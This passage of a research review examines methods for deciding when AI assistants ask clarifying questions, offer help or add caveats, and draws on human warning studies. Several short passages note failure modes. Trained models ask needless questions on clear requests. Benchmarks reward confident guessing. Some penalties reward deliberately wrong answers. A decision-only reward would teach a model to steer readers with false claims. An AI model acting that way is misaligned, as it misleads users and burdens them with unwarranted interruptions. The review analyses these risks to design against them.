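The accuracy gains were modest. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.49 when it answered immediately and 0.54 when it reasoned briefly and decided for itself whether to ask. REVOIR scored between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the word limit.

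### Learning a cook's preferences

REVOIR did much better in a simulated kitchen, where an agent had to make breakfast without knowing the person's preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. All the methods used Llama-3.1-70B, and the fine-tuned policy was a version trained further to ask useful questions. "Familiar people" are those whose preferences appeared in the training data or, for REVOIR, as examples in the prompt.

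| Method | Preferences met, familiar people | Preferences met, new people | Questions per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never ask | 28% | 29% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 44% | 43% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 52% | 51% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 52% | 50% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 59% | 56% | about 2 |

The comparison between REVOIR with examples and the fine-tuned policy isn't entirely fair, because REVOIR's prompt contained the complete preferences of the familiar people. But it also beat the fine-tuned policy when REVOIR was given no examples and when the two were tested on new people, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions.

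REVOIR's performance depends on how it represents preferences as well as on the formula. The version above keeps a separate probability for each preference, such as 70% for non-dairy milk. Another version used the same formula but kept a short list of complete profiles. Without examples, that version met only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as a model that decided for itself when to ask. A short list probably leaves out most combinations of preferences that a real person might have.

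### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a model with more time to reason would work out for itself when to ask. They gave GPT-5.4-mini the ambiguous factual questions at five levels of reasoning effort, without the calculation. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers think the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to consider whether they have understood the question.

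Asking less can be the right choice, though. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered without asking first and used more than minimal reasoning, it outscored every method that could ask questions. Its answers were long and covered several meanings of the question. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named the actors in four versions and mentioned a fifth. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model chooses between inferring the meaning, listing several meanings and asking. For the Santa question, listing is clearly better than asking, since the reader can find the right film in seconds.

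However, the scoring favoured listing because it didn't penalise length. GPT-5.4-mini named only the actor in the 1947 film, while Claude Haiku 4.5 added one sentence about the 1994 remake. Haiku's answer is probably the best of the three for most readers. Listing also has limits when an assistant acts for its user, because it can't book four flights and let the user pick one afterwards.

### When to ask during a long task

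REVOIR asked all its questions before it started to cook. On longer tasks, an agent also has to decide when to ask. The timing study by Gulati and colleagues covered 84 tasks from three benchmarks, with up to four models on each and more than 6,000 runs. The missing detail arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the model needed when it had full instructions, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions themselves, so the results measure how much an answer helps, not how well the agents ask.

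The steep early losses described earlier came from short tasks that needed 6 to 20 steps. On programming tasks, late answers remained useful. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Missing detail | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | Supplied at 50% | Supplied at 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% |
| Input, such as a data source | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% |
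| Constraint, such as a limit | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% |

These results contradict Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that an answer after the midpoint does more harm than no answer. Perhaps code is easier to revise than other work. Each figure covers only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences, such as the rise from 67% to 71%, mean little. On the third benchmark, simulated office work, the agents failed so often that the effect of timing on success was unclear. But the share of earlier steps that the agents wouldn't have taken with full instructions was zero when the answer came 10% of the way through the task, and rose to 22% when it came 90% of the way through.

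In 300 other sessions of office work, three models could ask questions at any time, and the prompt warned them that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the short tasks, a goal supplied that late lost most of its value. These models are now about a year old, but an evaluation that only counted questions would not show whether newer models also ask too late.

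An agent could account for timing by comparing the value of asking now with the value of asking after the next step, when it may have found the answer itself. It should also repeat the calculation as it works, because some gaps, like those in HiL-Bench, become visible only later.

### Estimates that share the same blind spots

In both methods, a single model produces nearly all the estimates. It lists what the user might want, assigns the probabilities, proposes the questions and predicts the replies. In REVOIR, it also rates how well each possible answer would suit each possible user. If the model's list leaves out the possibility that a parcel is for a wedding, none of its predicted replies will mention a date, and asking about the deadline will seem worthless. The program can't detect the omission by comparing the model's estimates with each other, because they all share it.

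Updating probabilities is another weak point. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports that models generally violate Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change a probability. Such errors can make a useless question look valuable. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure what the user wants, and a right guess is worth 10 points. It considers asking an irrelevant question, and the model raises its confidence to 70% for every reply it imagines. The program then values the question at 1 point, though it is worth nothing.

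This problem will probably shrink as models improve. Filbry and colleagues found that models did far better when they could reason and run code, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to following Bayes' theorem. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also found that larger models estimated unknown quantities better, but more reasoning effort brought no consistent gain. REVOIR ran GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off, so its results may understate what the method could do with a stronger setup.

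*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) argues for keeping an assistant's estimates separate from the rule that decides whether to act or ask. The advantage over leaving everything to the model is that when the assistant asks a pointless question, a developer can check whether it overestimated its uncertainty, the harm of a mistake or the usefulness of the reply, and correct that estimate.

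### Who sets the stakes and the costs

The program also needs information about how bad each mistake would be. Dong and colleagues made a right diagnosis worth ten times as much as a right animal, but gave all wrong diagnoses the same score. Mistaking appendicitis for constipation therefore counted the same as the reverse, although the first mistake could be fatal. With this scoring, the program only has to find the most likely condition. The larger reward justifies more questions. The test doesn't include a case like the wedding dress, where higher stakes make a question unnecessary.

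The researchers also chose the penalty for asking a question. In Dong and colleagues' tests every question had the same penalty, whereas a real user may find the tenth much more annoying than the first. In the factual test, REVOIR penalized only words above a limit, so a short question with a short reply had no penalty, even though it still interrupts the user. Developers also can't count on a higher penalty to reduce interruptions. When Dong and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.01 to 0.05, GPT-4.1's average number of questions about animals fell only from 11.8 to 11.5, while Gemini's halved.

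Calculating whether to ask takes time and money. With five yes/no questions to compare, Dong and colleagues' program needs roughly 16 calls to the model per round: one to propose the questions, five to predict the replies and ten to update the probabilities. REVOIR used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) per factual question with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2,600 when the model decided for itself. That much computation is reasonable before an expensive booking but wasteful for most everyday questions.

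*Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) addresses the same problem in deciding when an agent should ask a critic for a second opinion. It treats the exact value of that opinion as impractical to calculate, so it uses easily computed signs that the agent is unsure. An assistant could use such signs to decide when to run the full calculation, but it would then skip cases where it is confident but wrong, or where it is only slightly unsure but a mistake could do great harm.

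### Permission and caveats

An earlier objection to the formula was that it gives almost no value to asking for consent when the assistant is nearly sure the user would agree. *Proactive Service Agents* offers a way round this by counting a change in what the user has authorised as an effect of the answer. If an assistant can't pass on a customer's phone number without permission, asking is valuable even when a yes is almost certain, because the yes allows the assistant to share the number. Someone still has to decide which actions need permission.

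Dong and colleagues' program and REVOIR both choose between asking and acting, so neither decides whether to attach a caveat. REVOIR comes closer because its action can be a written answer, which could include a caveat. But in the factual test it wrote only one answer at a time, so it never compared a plain answer with the same answer plus a caveat. It also scored answers by how well they fitted what the user might have meant, not by what the user would do after reading them.

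A developer could extend the method by having the model write an answer with and without a caveat and predict the user's decision after each, as Horvitz and Barry did for flight engineers. This would apply the same test to caveats as to questions, but it would also depend on the model predicting how people respond to warnings.

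## Training models to raise what matters

REVOIR and the program by Dong and colleagues make many extra calls to a model before each question. Training could instead teach the model to raise the right doubts without a separate calculation. Most of the methods below use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times and a program gives each attempt a score called the *reward*. Training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more common, so what the model learns depends on what the reward measures.

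### What the reward has to count

Suppose a developer trains the shop owner's assistant on two kinds of request. In half the requests, the assistant doesn't know whether the parcel has a deadline. Most parcels don't, so a guess gives the right postage 90% of the time. In the other half, it doesn't know the exact weight, which doesn't affect the choice of postage. The assistant can choose straight away or ask first, and asking always leads to the right choice. A right choice earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 5, and each question loses 0.2. The table compares this scoring rule with two that each leave out part of it.

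| Reward rule | Deadline unknown: guess | Deadline unknown: ask | Weight unknown: choose | Weight unknown: ask | Lesson learned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Complete | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Ask about the deadline only |
| Questions are free | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Ask every time |
| Wrong choices lose nothing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Never ask |

If training doesn't penalize questions, asking is never worse than choosing straight away, so a model with any doubt about which kind of request it has should always ask. Guessing a detail such as a deadline scores higher than asking about it if training doesn't penalize wrong choices, so the model learns to guess as if it were sure.

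The training requests matter as much as the rule. If the deadline were unknown in all of them, even the complete rule would teach the model to ask every time, because it would never see a case where not asking scores higher. The stakes also have to vary. With these numbers, asking scores higher whenever the chance of a wrong choice is above one in thirty, and a model could learn that threshold without learning anything about stakes.

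### Grading that pays for guesses

Many benchmarks count only right answers, which makes guessing the best strategy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare two imaginary models that are identical except that one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher, so developers who tune their models for such benchmarks may be training them to guess. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

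Kalai and colleagues also show that initial training on large amounts of text causes a model to make errors, even if the text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but grading that gives no credit for such admissions discourages them.

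Kalai, Nachum and colleagues doubt that a few extra tests for invented answers will help while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*, makes a version of this argument and proposes "open rubric" versions of existing benchmarks, which state the penalty for an error to the model. RiskEval also stated the penalty, but the models it tested mostly ignored it, so stating the penalty in a test is probably not enough unless training uses it too.

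The arithmetic is clearly right, but how much of the guessing it explains is less certain. Gemini 4 Argon's guessing rate of 4% suggests that developers can resist the incentive to guess. Penalties for wrong answers teach a model when to doubt its answer, but not which of its doubts the user needs to hear.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Training that rewards only correct answers has the same flaw as the benchmarks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with its answer. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

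c − (q − c)²

If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a probability q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. An answer that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.36 on average if the model says 60%, but only 0.20 if it says 100%.

Some penalties for bad calibration could encourage a model to give answers it knows are wrong. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at 50% confidence would receive an average reward of about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would receive 0.

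Damani and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on questions about short texts, some with the relevant paragraphs removed. Training for correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 37 percentage points. Training with their reward gave almost the same accuracy, 62.1%, and cut the error to 3 points. On six other sets of questions, the model trained with their reward had an error of 21 points, compared with 46 for the one trained for correctness alone and 40 for the original model, so much but not all of the improvement carried over.

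This reward does not depend on the stakes, and it is weakest for small risks of serious harm. A cook who should be 99% sure that a sauce contains no peanuts, but claims to be 100% sure, loses only 0.0001 points on average. Training would hardly correct that error, even though a guest with a peanut allergy needs to know about the 1% chance.

### CIGAsk

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train a model to decide when to ask and what to ask. In one example, a company's table lists figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" without giving a year. A model that had only been prompted to ask requested "more context", received the same question reworded, and gave a wrong figure. A model trained with their method, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure for 2019.

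CIGAsk adds up three rewards. One is for the final answer, scored from 0 to 1 by how many words it shares with the correct answer. Another, called *counterfactual information gain*, credits each question for the reply it gets. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply deleted:

gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

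If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. The program limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so this question would receive 0.33 points. A vague question that gets a vague reply receives almost none. The copy stays frozen so that the standard doesn't shift as the model learns. When Li and colleagues had the model score its own questions as it trained, its final answers got much worse.

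The third reward depends on whether human annotators labelled the request as ambiguous. Asking about an ambiguous request earns 0.3 points, and failing to ask loses 0.3. Asking about a clear request also loses 0.3, while answering it directly earns nothing extra.

The model first learned to imitate about 1,300 example conversations. During reinforcement learning, it made five attempts at each training request, with up to three questions per attempt. GPT-4o played the user and was instructed to answer only what the model asked and to object to vague questions. Training the larger of two models took about 22 hours on eight H100 chips.

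The main test, PACIFIC, has 1,952 questions about financial reports. All the models below are versions of Qwen2.5.

| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Imitation only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk, 3 billion parameters | 0.673 | 54% | 18% |
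| CIGAsk, 7 billion parameters | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

CIGAsk also did well when trained separately on two other datasets. On AbgCoQA, which has questions about passages of text, the larger model scored 0.724, compared with 0.638 for imitation alone. On AmbigNQ, which has general-knowledge questions, it got 51.1% exactly right, compared with 10.9% for imitation alone. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could be luck.

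The larger model asked for clarification on 26% of clear questions, and only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. In a thousand such questions, it would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about 60% of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary. The same method reduced the rate for clear questions to 3% in another model, Gemma 2 9B, which still asked about roughly 81% of the ambiguous ones. The reward therefore doesn't inevitably cause over-asking, though Li and colleagues don't explain why the models differed.

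Removing the information gain from the reward lowered the larger model's answer score to 0.744, but the model also asked about fewer clear questions (17%). Without the ambiguity bonus instead, it asked about only 17% of ambiguous questions. With neither, it asked about 9%, even though asking then carried no penalty. The reward table above implies that this reward favours constant asking, but the model was asking no questions when the imitation stage ended, so it probably had few successful ones to learn from.

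The information gain measures how much uncertainty a reply removes more than how much it improves decisions. It is better than entropy in one respect, because a reply that makes the frozen model confident of a wrong answer lowers the question's score. But a rise in the correct answer's probability from 1% to 3% earns as much as a rise from 30% to 90%, although the model would probably still answer wrongly in the first case. The gain also doesn't depend on what the user will do with the figure, so asking about the year earns the same credit whether the user is curious or about to file a tax return.

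The reward for the final answer measures a result, but it treats all mistakes of the same size alike. The bonus rewards detecting ambiguity, whether or not the ambiguity is material. If the figures for 2018 and 2019 were identical, asking about the year could still earn 0.3 points. CIGAsk also lacks a true penalty per flag, because extra questions about an ambiguous request don't reduce the reward.

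### Charging for questions and interruptions

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, include such a price. Their reward is

accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

with accuracy scored from 0 to 100. The assistant sees the prices α and β in its instructions and can guess, ask one question, or list several answers. The method tries out many conversations with a simulated user, works out which sequence of actions does best on average across the possible meanings, and trains the model on good examples of it. Averaging matters because a lucky guess would otherwise look like good judgment.

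On ambiguous PACIFIC questions, the trained model's average reward was 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking and 42.4 for always answering directly. On clear questions, it scored 65.7, compared with 46.9 for always asking and 56.9 for always answering directly. It asked less as the penalty for asking rose, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the same penalties in its instructions but no special training, asked more. The trained model was less reliable on individual requests. When raising the penalty from 0 to 20 changed the best action on PACIFIC, it made the right change 62% of the time.

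The same two penalties can partly represent stakes. Making every mistake ten times as bad has the same effect on the best action as dividing both penalties by ten. But scaling the penalties doesn't help when one mistake is much worse than another. For example, a wedding dress that arrives late is much worse than one that arrives early at unnecessary expense.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, train small models on decisions of this kind, where one mistake costs more than the other. In one example, a college can offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the risk of dropping out exceeds 100/1,100, or 9.1%. In half the cases, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant sentences of similar length, such as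 how many minutes the support takes. The model then had to name any missing costs and decline to choose. Models prompted for a short answer correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training on correct responses, they did so in 85% to 99.7%.

This is good evidence that models can learn to distinguish a cost from an irrelevant detail, but a missing cost isn't always material. If the student were 95% likely to drop out, support would be the right choice unless it cost more than 19,000. A sensible adviser would recommend it without asking about the cost, but Yamin and colleagues' training would teach the model to stop. The training also doesn't penalize stopping, except by counting it as an error when no cost is missing.

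Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, apply prices to offers of help that the user hasn't requested. A model watches someone code or write and estimates the probability that they need help (n) and the probability that they would accept it (a). If F is the cost of an unwanted offer and M the cost of missed help, an offer has an expected cost of (1 − a)F and silence has one of a × n × M. The assistant should speak up when

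a ≥ F / (F + nM)

When M is twice F, the acceptance threshold is 36% if help is 90% likely to be needed and 83% if it is 10% likely. PRISM reasons longer only when the estimate is close to the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases.

The researchers trained a small model on 1,800 examples labelled by a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. On the test, 22.9% of the small model's offers of help were unwanted, compared with 27.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.2% for an earlier trained assistant, and it missed only about 1% of chances to help. Human judges also found fewer unwanted offers from it than from DeepSeek-R1. However, an appendix gives a different threshold for the code, one that rises rather than falls as help becomes more necessary, so it is unclear how far the results support the rule above.

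A user's willingness to accept an offer is also an imperfect test of whether the assistant should make it, because people may welcome trivial tips and dismiss a warning they ought to heed. Fu and colleagues recommend a separate safeguard so that the gate can't suppress critical security warnings.

### Scoring the whole conversation

A question may prove useful only several messages later. According to Li and colleagues, STaR-GATE (2024) trained a model on its own question-and-answer conversations, filtered by how well they turned out. *CollabLLM* (2025) presents a method that simulates ways the conversation could continue after each reply, scores those conversations against the user's goal, and uses the scores to reward the reply. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes UserRL, which rewards success over several rounds with a simulated user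 in tasks such as travel planning.

Looking ahead should help with doubts that matter only together, such as the two about the parcel locker, because a reward for the whole conversation can credit both questions. But it can also credit a useless question that happened to be asked in a successful conversation.

InfoPO (Li et al., 2026) scores each question separately by how much the user's reply changes the probabilities of the agent's next actions. This is close to the idea that a doubt is material if it could change the choice, but the score gives credit for a change whether or not the new action is better.

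In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a hidden note before each action, listing what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. Training compares what the agent did next in different attempts that had reached a similar point. With a small model and a user whose replies were partly missing, success on booking tasks was 76.8%, compared with 72.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 74.0% for InfoPO. Three runs of one other setup differed by as much as 6.1 points, so the improvement may be partly due to chance. The test measured only success, so an agent that asked needless questions could still get a perfect score.

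### Training caveats by their effect on a reader

All these methods train models' questions, offers, refusals or stated confidence. The closest method for training caveats in written answers comes from an older paper, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). A model writes a long answer, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is higher when the reader assigns more probability to the correct answer. A caveat therefore raises the reward if it makes the reader's forecast more accurate, but a generic one such as "I may make mistakes" should raise it very little.

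A better forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision. For the ordinary parcel, a caveat that corrects the owner's estimate of the late-delivery rate from 5% to 10% improves the forecast but not the choice of postage. A developer could have the simulated reader choose the postage after reading the answer, then reward the model more when the outcome costs less and subtract a small penalty for each caveat. None of the 2026 studies described here trains models to give caveats this way.

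Rewarding a model only for the reader's decision would teach it to steer people. If express post is the better choice, for example, the model could earn the full reward by falsely claiming that standard post is nearly always late. Rewarding the accuracy of its forecast as well would penalise the exaggeration, so the two rewards probably need to go together.

### Changing the price, the user or the subject

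A trained policy is much more useful if it still works in conditions it didn't meet in training. A change in the penalty for raising a flag seems the easiest such condition to handle. Berant and colleagues' model adjusted smoothly to new penalties, though these lay between penalties it had seen. PRISM lets a developer change the penalties without retraining. As the penalty for an unwanted offer rose from 0.25 to 1.2 times the penalty for missed help, the share of unwanted offers fell from 29.6% to 23.2%, and the share of chances to help that PRISM took fell from 100% to 89.6%.

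Agents have more difficulty when the user changes. Bao and colleagues trained agents with a simulated user who gave complete replies, then hid each sentence of those replies with 40% probability. For a four-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on customer-service tasks and from 85.5% to 74.6% on booking tasks. Ordinary training with the incomplete replies gave similar results, 39.2% and 74.8%.

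When a sentence was hidden, telling the agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often but changed success by less than two points. The agents also listed about half of the details they had already received as missing. In a separate test, one request at the right point helped far more than asking every time something was hidden. The agents needed to know what was missing, and asking more questions did little to make up for not knowing.

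CIGAsk depends on good replies during training. Li and colleagues got similar results when they replaced GPT-4o with a smaller model as the simulated user. When they used an even smaller model, the trained assistant asked about only 46% of ambiguous questions. That model gave a reply that fitted the user's meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked. Real users could cause a similar problem, because people in the Ask2Decide sessions often withheld the fact that would have corrected a plan.

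Results for new subjects are mixed. PRISM's combined score for precision and recall fell only slightly, from 85.1% on coding to 81.4% on writing, which was rare in its training data. Yamin and colleagues' models generally applied the costs almost as well to unfamiliar subjects, but did poorly when the costs came in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet instead of insurance. In those cases, 16% to 43% of the decisions by models trained to give short answers contradicted the probabilities they had stated.

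CIGAsk's results on AbgCoQA and AmbigNQ don't show transfer between datasets, because Li and colleagues retrained the model for each. Without retraining, the model trained on PACIFIC asked for clarification on 5.6% of questions in TriviaQA and 9.4% in NQ Open, both general-knowledge sets. Li and colleagues take these low rates as a sign of restraint. But 79% of the questions in AmbigNQ, which comes from the same source as NQ Open, are ambiguous. Even if that share is unusually high, the model may have missed many ambiguous questions in NQ Open.

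Nearly all the trained models here have between two and twelve billion parameters, so the results may not hold for leading assistants. Training also isn't clearly better than calculating, since REVOIR beat a fine-tuned policy in the simulated kitchen. None of these studies gave a trained policy to people making their own decisions. They also didn't test whether a model that had learned to ask good questions wrote better caveats, or whether a trained model would stay silent about a doubt when higher stakes had already settled the choice, as in the wedding dress example.

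## How people choose, read and ignore warnings

Many of the models above were trained with simulated users, who read every message. Real users skim, skip caveats and sometimes trust an answer despite a clear warning. Studies of warnings suggest which ones people act on, and the questions people ask show how they decide that a doubt is worth raising.

### When people stop to ask

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, tested whether people ask clarifying questions when asking is the best choice according to decision theory. In the first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. They could list everything, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had four or eight drinks, and customers were either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to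 want one particular kind.

With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they didn't know which kind the customer wanted. With four, not knowing had no clear effect on how often they asked, but they listed all four more often. This is sensible, because the list is short and makes the question unnecessary.

The model that best fitted these choices uses expected regret, which equals the value of perfect information. A list of the right kind of drink is worth 1, a list of the wrong kind 0, and a complete list slightly less than 1 because it takes longer. The model finds the best reply available without asking and calculates its expected regret, R. The probability of asking is then

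P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(R − c)))

where c is the regret at which people are equally likely to ask or answer, and τ (the Greek letter tau) sets how sharply asking increases around that point. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated c at 0.18 and τ at 3.6. With their average estimates for the other quantities, the formula gives these results:

| Situation | Best reply without asking | Expected regret | Predicted share who ask |
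|---|---|---:|---:|
| Eight drinks, preference unknown | List everything | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight drinks, preference almost certain | List the likely kind | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four drinks, preference unknown | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four drinks, preference almost certain | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |

Versions of the model that left out either the uncertainty or the burden of a long answer fitted the choices less well. But people's threshold for asking seems to be very gradual. The formula predicts that 34% of people would ask even with zero regret, although the experiment didn't test this. When participants had no idea what the customer wanted and listed only one kind of drink, they tended to pick the kind that the description had mentioned last. The model doesn't account for this habit, which has nothing to do with regret.

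In the second experiment, 120 people read instructions and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond in various ways. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. A little uncertainty, such as a second cabinet, raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but more uncertainty, such as a third cabinet, made no further difference. Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, where any uncertainty is enough to make people consider asking. But someone who guesses between two cabinets is wrong half the time, so the experiment suggests that the threshold is below a 50% chance of error. It can't show whether people would ask when the chance of error is 5%.

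The seriousness of a mistake had a fairly small effect on how people rated asking. Mistakes ranged from trivial, such as opening the wrong cabinet, to serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Serious consequences raised the rating for asking by 4.5 points on average, while the first bit of uncertainty raised it by 21 points when a mistake was serious and 19 when it was trivial. People may not weigh the stakes very carefully, at least in imagined situations where they have nothing to lose. Or asking a friend may take so little effort that it's worthwhile even for a cabinet. The experiments didn't vary the effort of asking, so they can't separate these explanations. Either way, an assistant trained to imitate these people would learn to ask when it faces an obvious choice, but wouldn't learn much about stakes.

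### Alerts that doctors override

*The Impact of Materiality* (2005) reviews long-running accounting research on how auditors, and the people who prepare and use company accounts, judge materiality. Medicine offers evidence from everyday practice, because hospital software can record every warning that a doctor dismisses. The software shows an alert when, for example, a new prescription may interact with another drug or trigger a recorded allergy. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert.

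*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. But an override doesn't always mean the doctor ignored the warning. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. Their most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27%). If the doctors did what they said, these alerts affected patients' care even though the software counted them as overridden.

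Researchers can also ask experts whether an override was appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, one of the studies in the review, covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts in American primary care. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts, and experts judged 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. If that share held for all the overrides, prescribers rightly overrode about 41 of every 100 alerts and wrongly overrode about 19. These two estimates are rough because the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often.

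The prescribers faced many false alarms but also dismissed some important warnings, even though the designers had already screened the alerts to leave out most unimportant ones. Many of the wrongly dismissed alerts concerned a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome (a dangerous drug reaction). In all five reviewed studies that looked at harm, wrongly dismissing alerts increased adverse drug effects.

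The experts in each study usually agreed closely about which overrides were appropriate, with agreement scores between 0.79 and 0.97 (1 is perfect). But the share of interaction overrides they judged appropriate varied widely across studies, from none in one to more than 80% in others. In two studies of outpatient prescribing between 2009 and 2011, the shares were 12% and 68%.

Differences between the samples may explain part of this gap, but the criteria probably matter too. Each team wrote its own criteria and revised them until its members agreed, so a high agreement score shows mainly that the experts applied the same criteria. Similarly, if a developer asks a panel to grade an assistant's caveats, the panel might agree almost perfectly, and a second panel with different instructions might reach the opposite conclusion.

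Even alerts that software labels as serious can be mostly false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations. Some false alarms arose because the software flagged drugs given too far apart to interact, and others because it didn't use patient data such as heart-rhythm measurements. One combination of two types of blood thinner produced half of the alerts. An AI assistant's unnecessary caveats may be similarly concentrated, in which case a developer could remove many of them by examining the few most common.

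Doctors and researchers often blame such overrides on *alert fatigue*, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many unimportant warnings. This is plausible, but a high override rate doesn't prove it. A doctor who overrides 90% of alerts because 90% are pointless is using the system well. To demonstrate fatigue, researchers would have to vary the number of pointless alerts and see whether doctors then missed more of the same important ones. The studies in the review were observational, so they show that doctors miss important alerts in systems with many false ones, but not how many they would miss if there were fewer false ones.

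### Specific and vague warnings to investors

Since 2005, American companies have had to describe their main risks in their annual reports. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific these descriptions are by counting names of people, places and organisations, as well as sums of money, percentages, dates and times. By this measure, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" is more specific than a sentence about an unnamed region and supplier. The average description had about five specific items per hundred words.

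Hope and colleagues studied 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011 and found that share prices moved more after companies described their risks more specifically. The effect was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in specificity (a typical difference between reports) added 0.08 percentage points to an average three-day price movement of about 4%, and raised trading volume by about 2%. As a check, they took each company's reports from 2001 to 2004, before the risk-disclosure requirement, and assigned them the specificity score of its 2006 report. Those scores didn't predict price movements, so lasting differences between companies probably don't explain the result.

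A price movement shows that investors reacted, but not that they made better decisions, so the evidence on analysts is more useful here. Analysts at Morgan Stanley publish an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each share as well as their main forecast. If they judge risk well, the main forecast should tend to be less accurate when the gap between the other two is wide. Across 627 cases, this was true for companies with the most specific risk descriptions but not for those with the least specific. Specific warnings may therefore help readers judge how uncertain they should be. But the sample was small and came from a single bank, and companies that write specific warnings may be easier to analyse for other reasons.

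Specific information isn't necessarily material. "On 3 May our Paris office paid Staples $40 for stationery" would score very high for specificity. A developer who rewarded an assistant for including names and numbers in its caveats could therefore get caveats that are precise but trivial.

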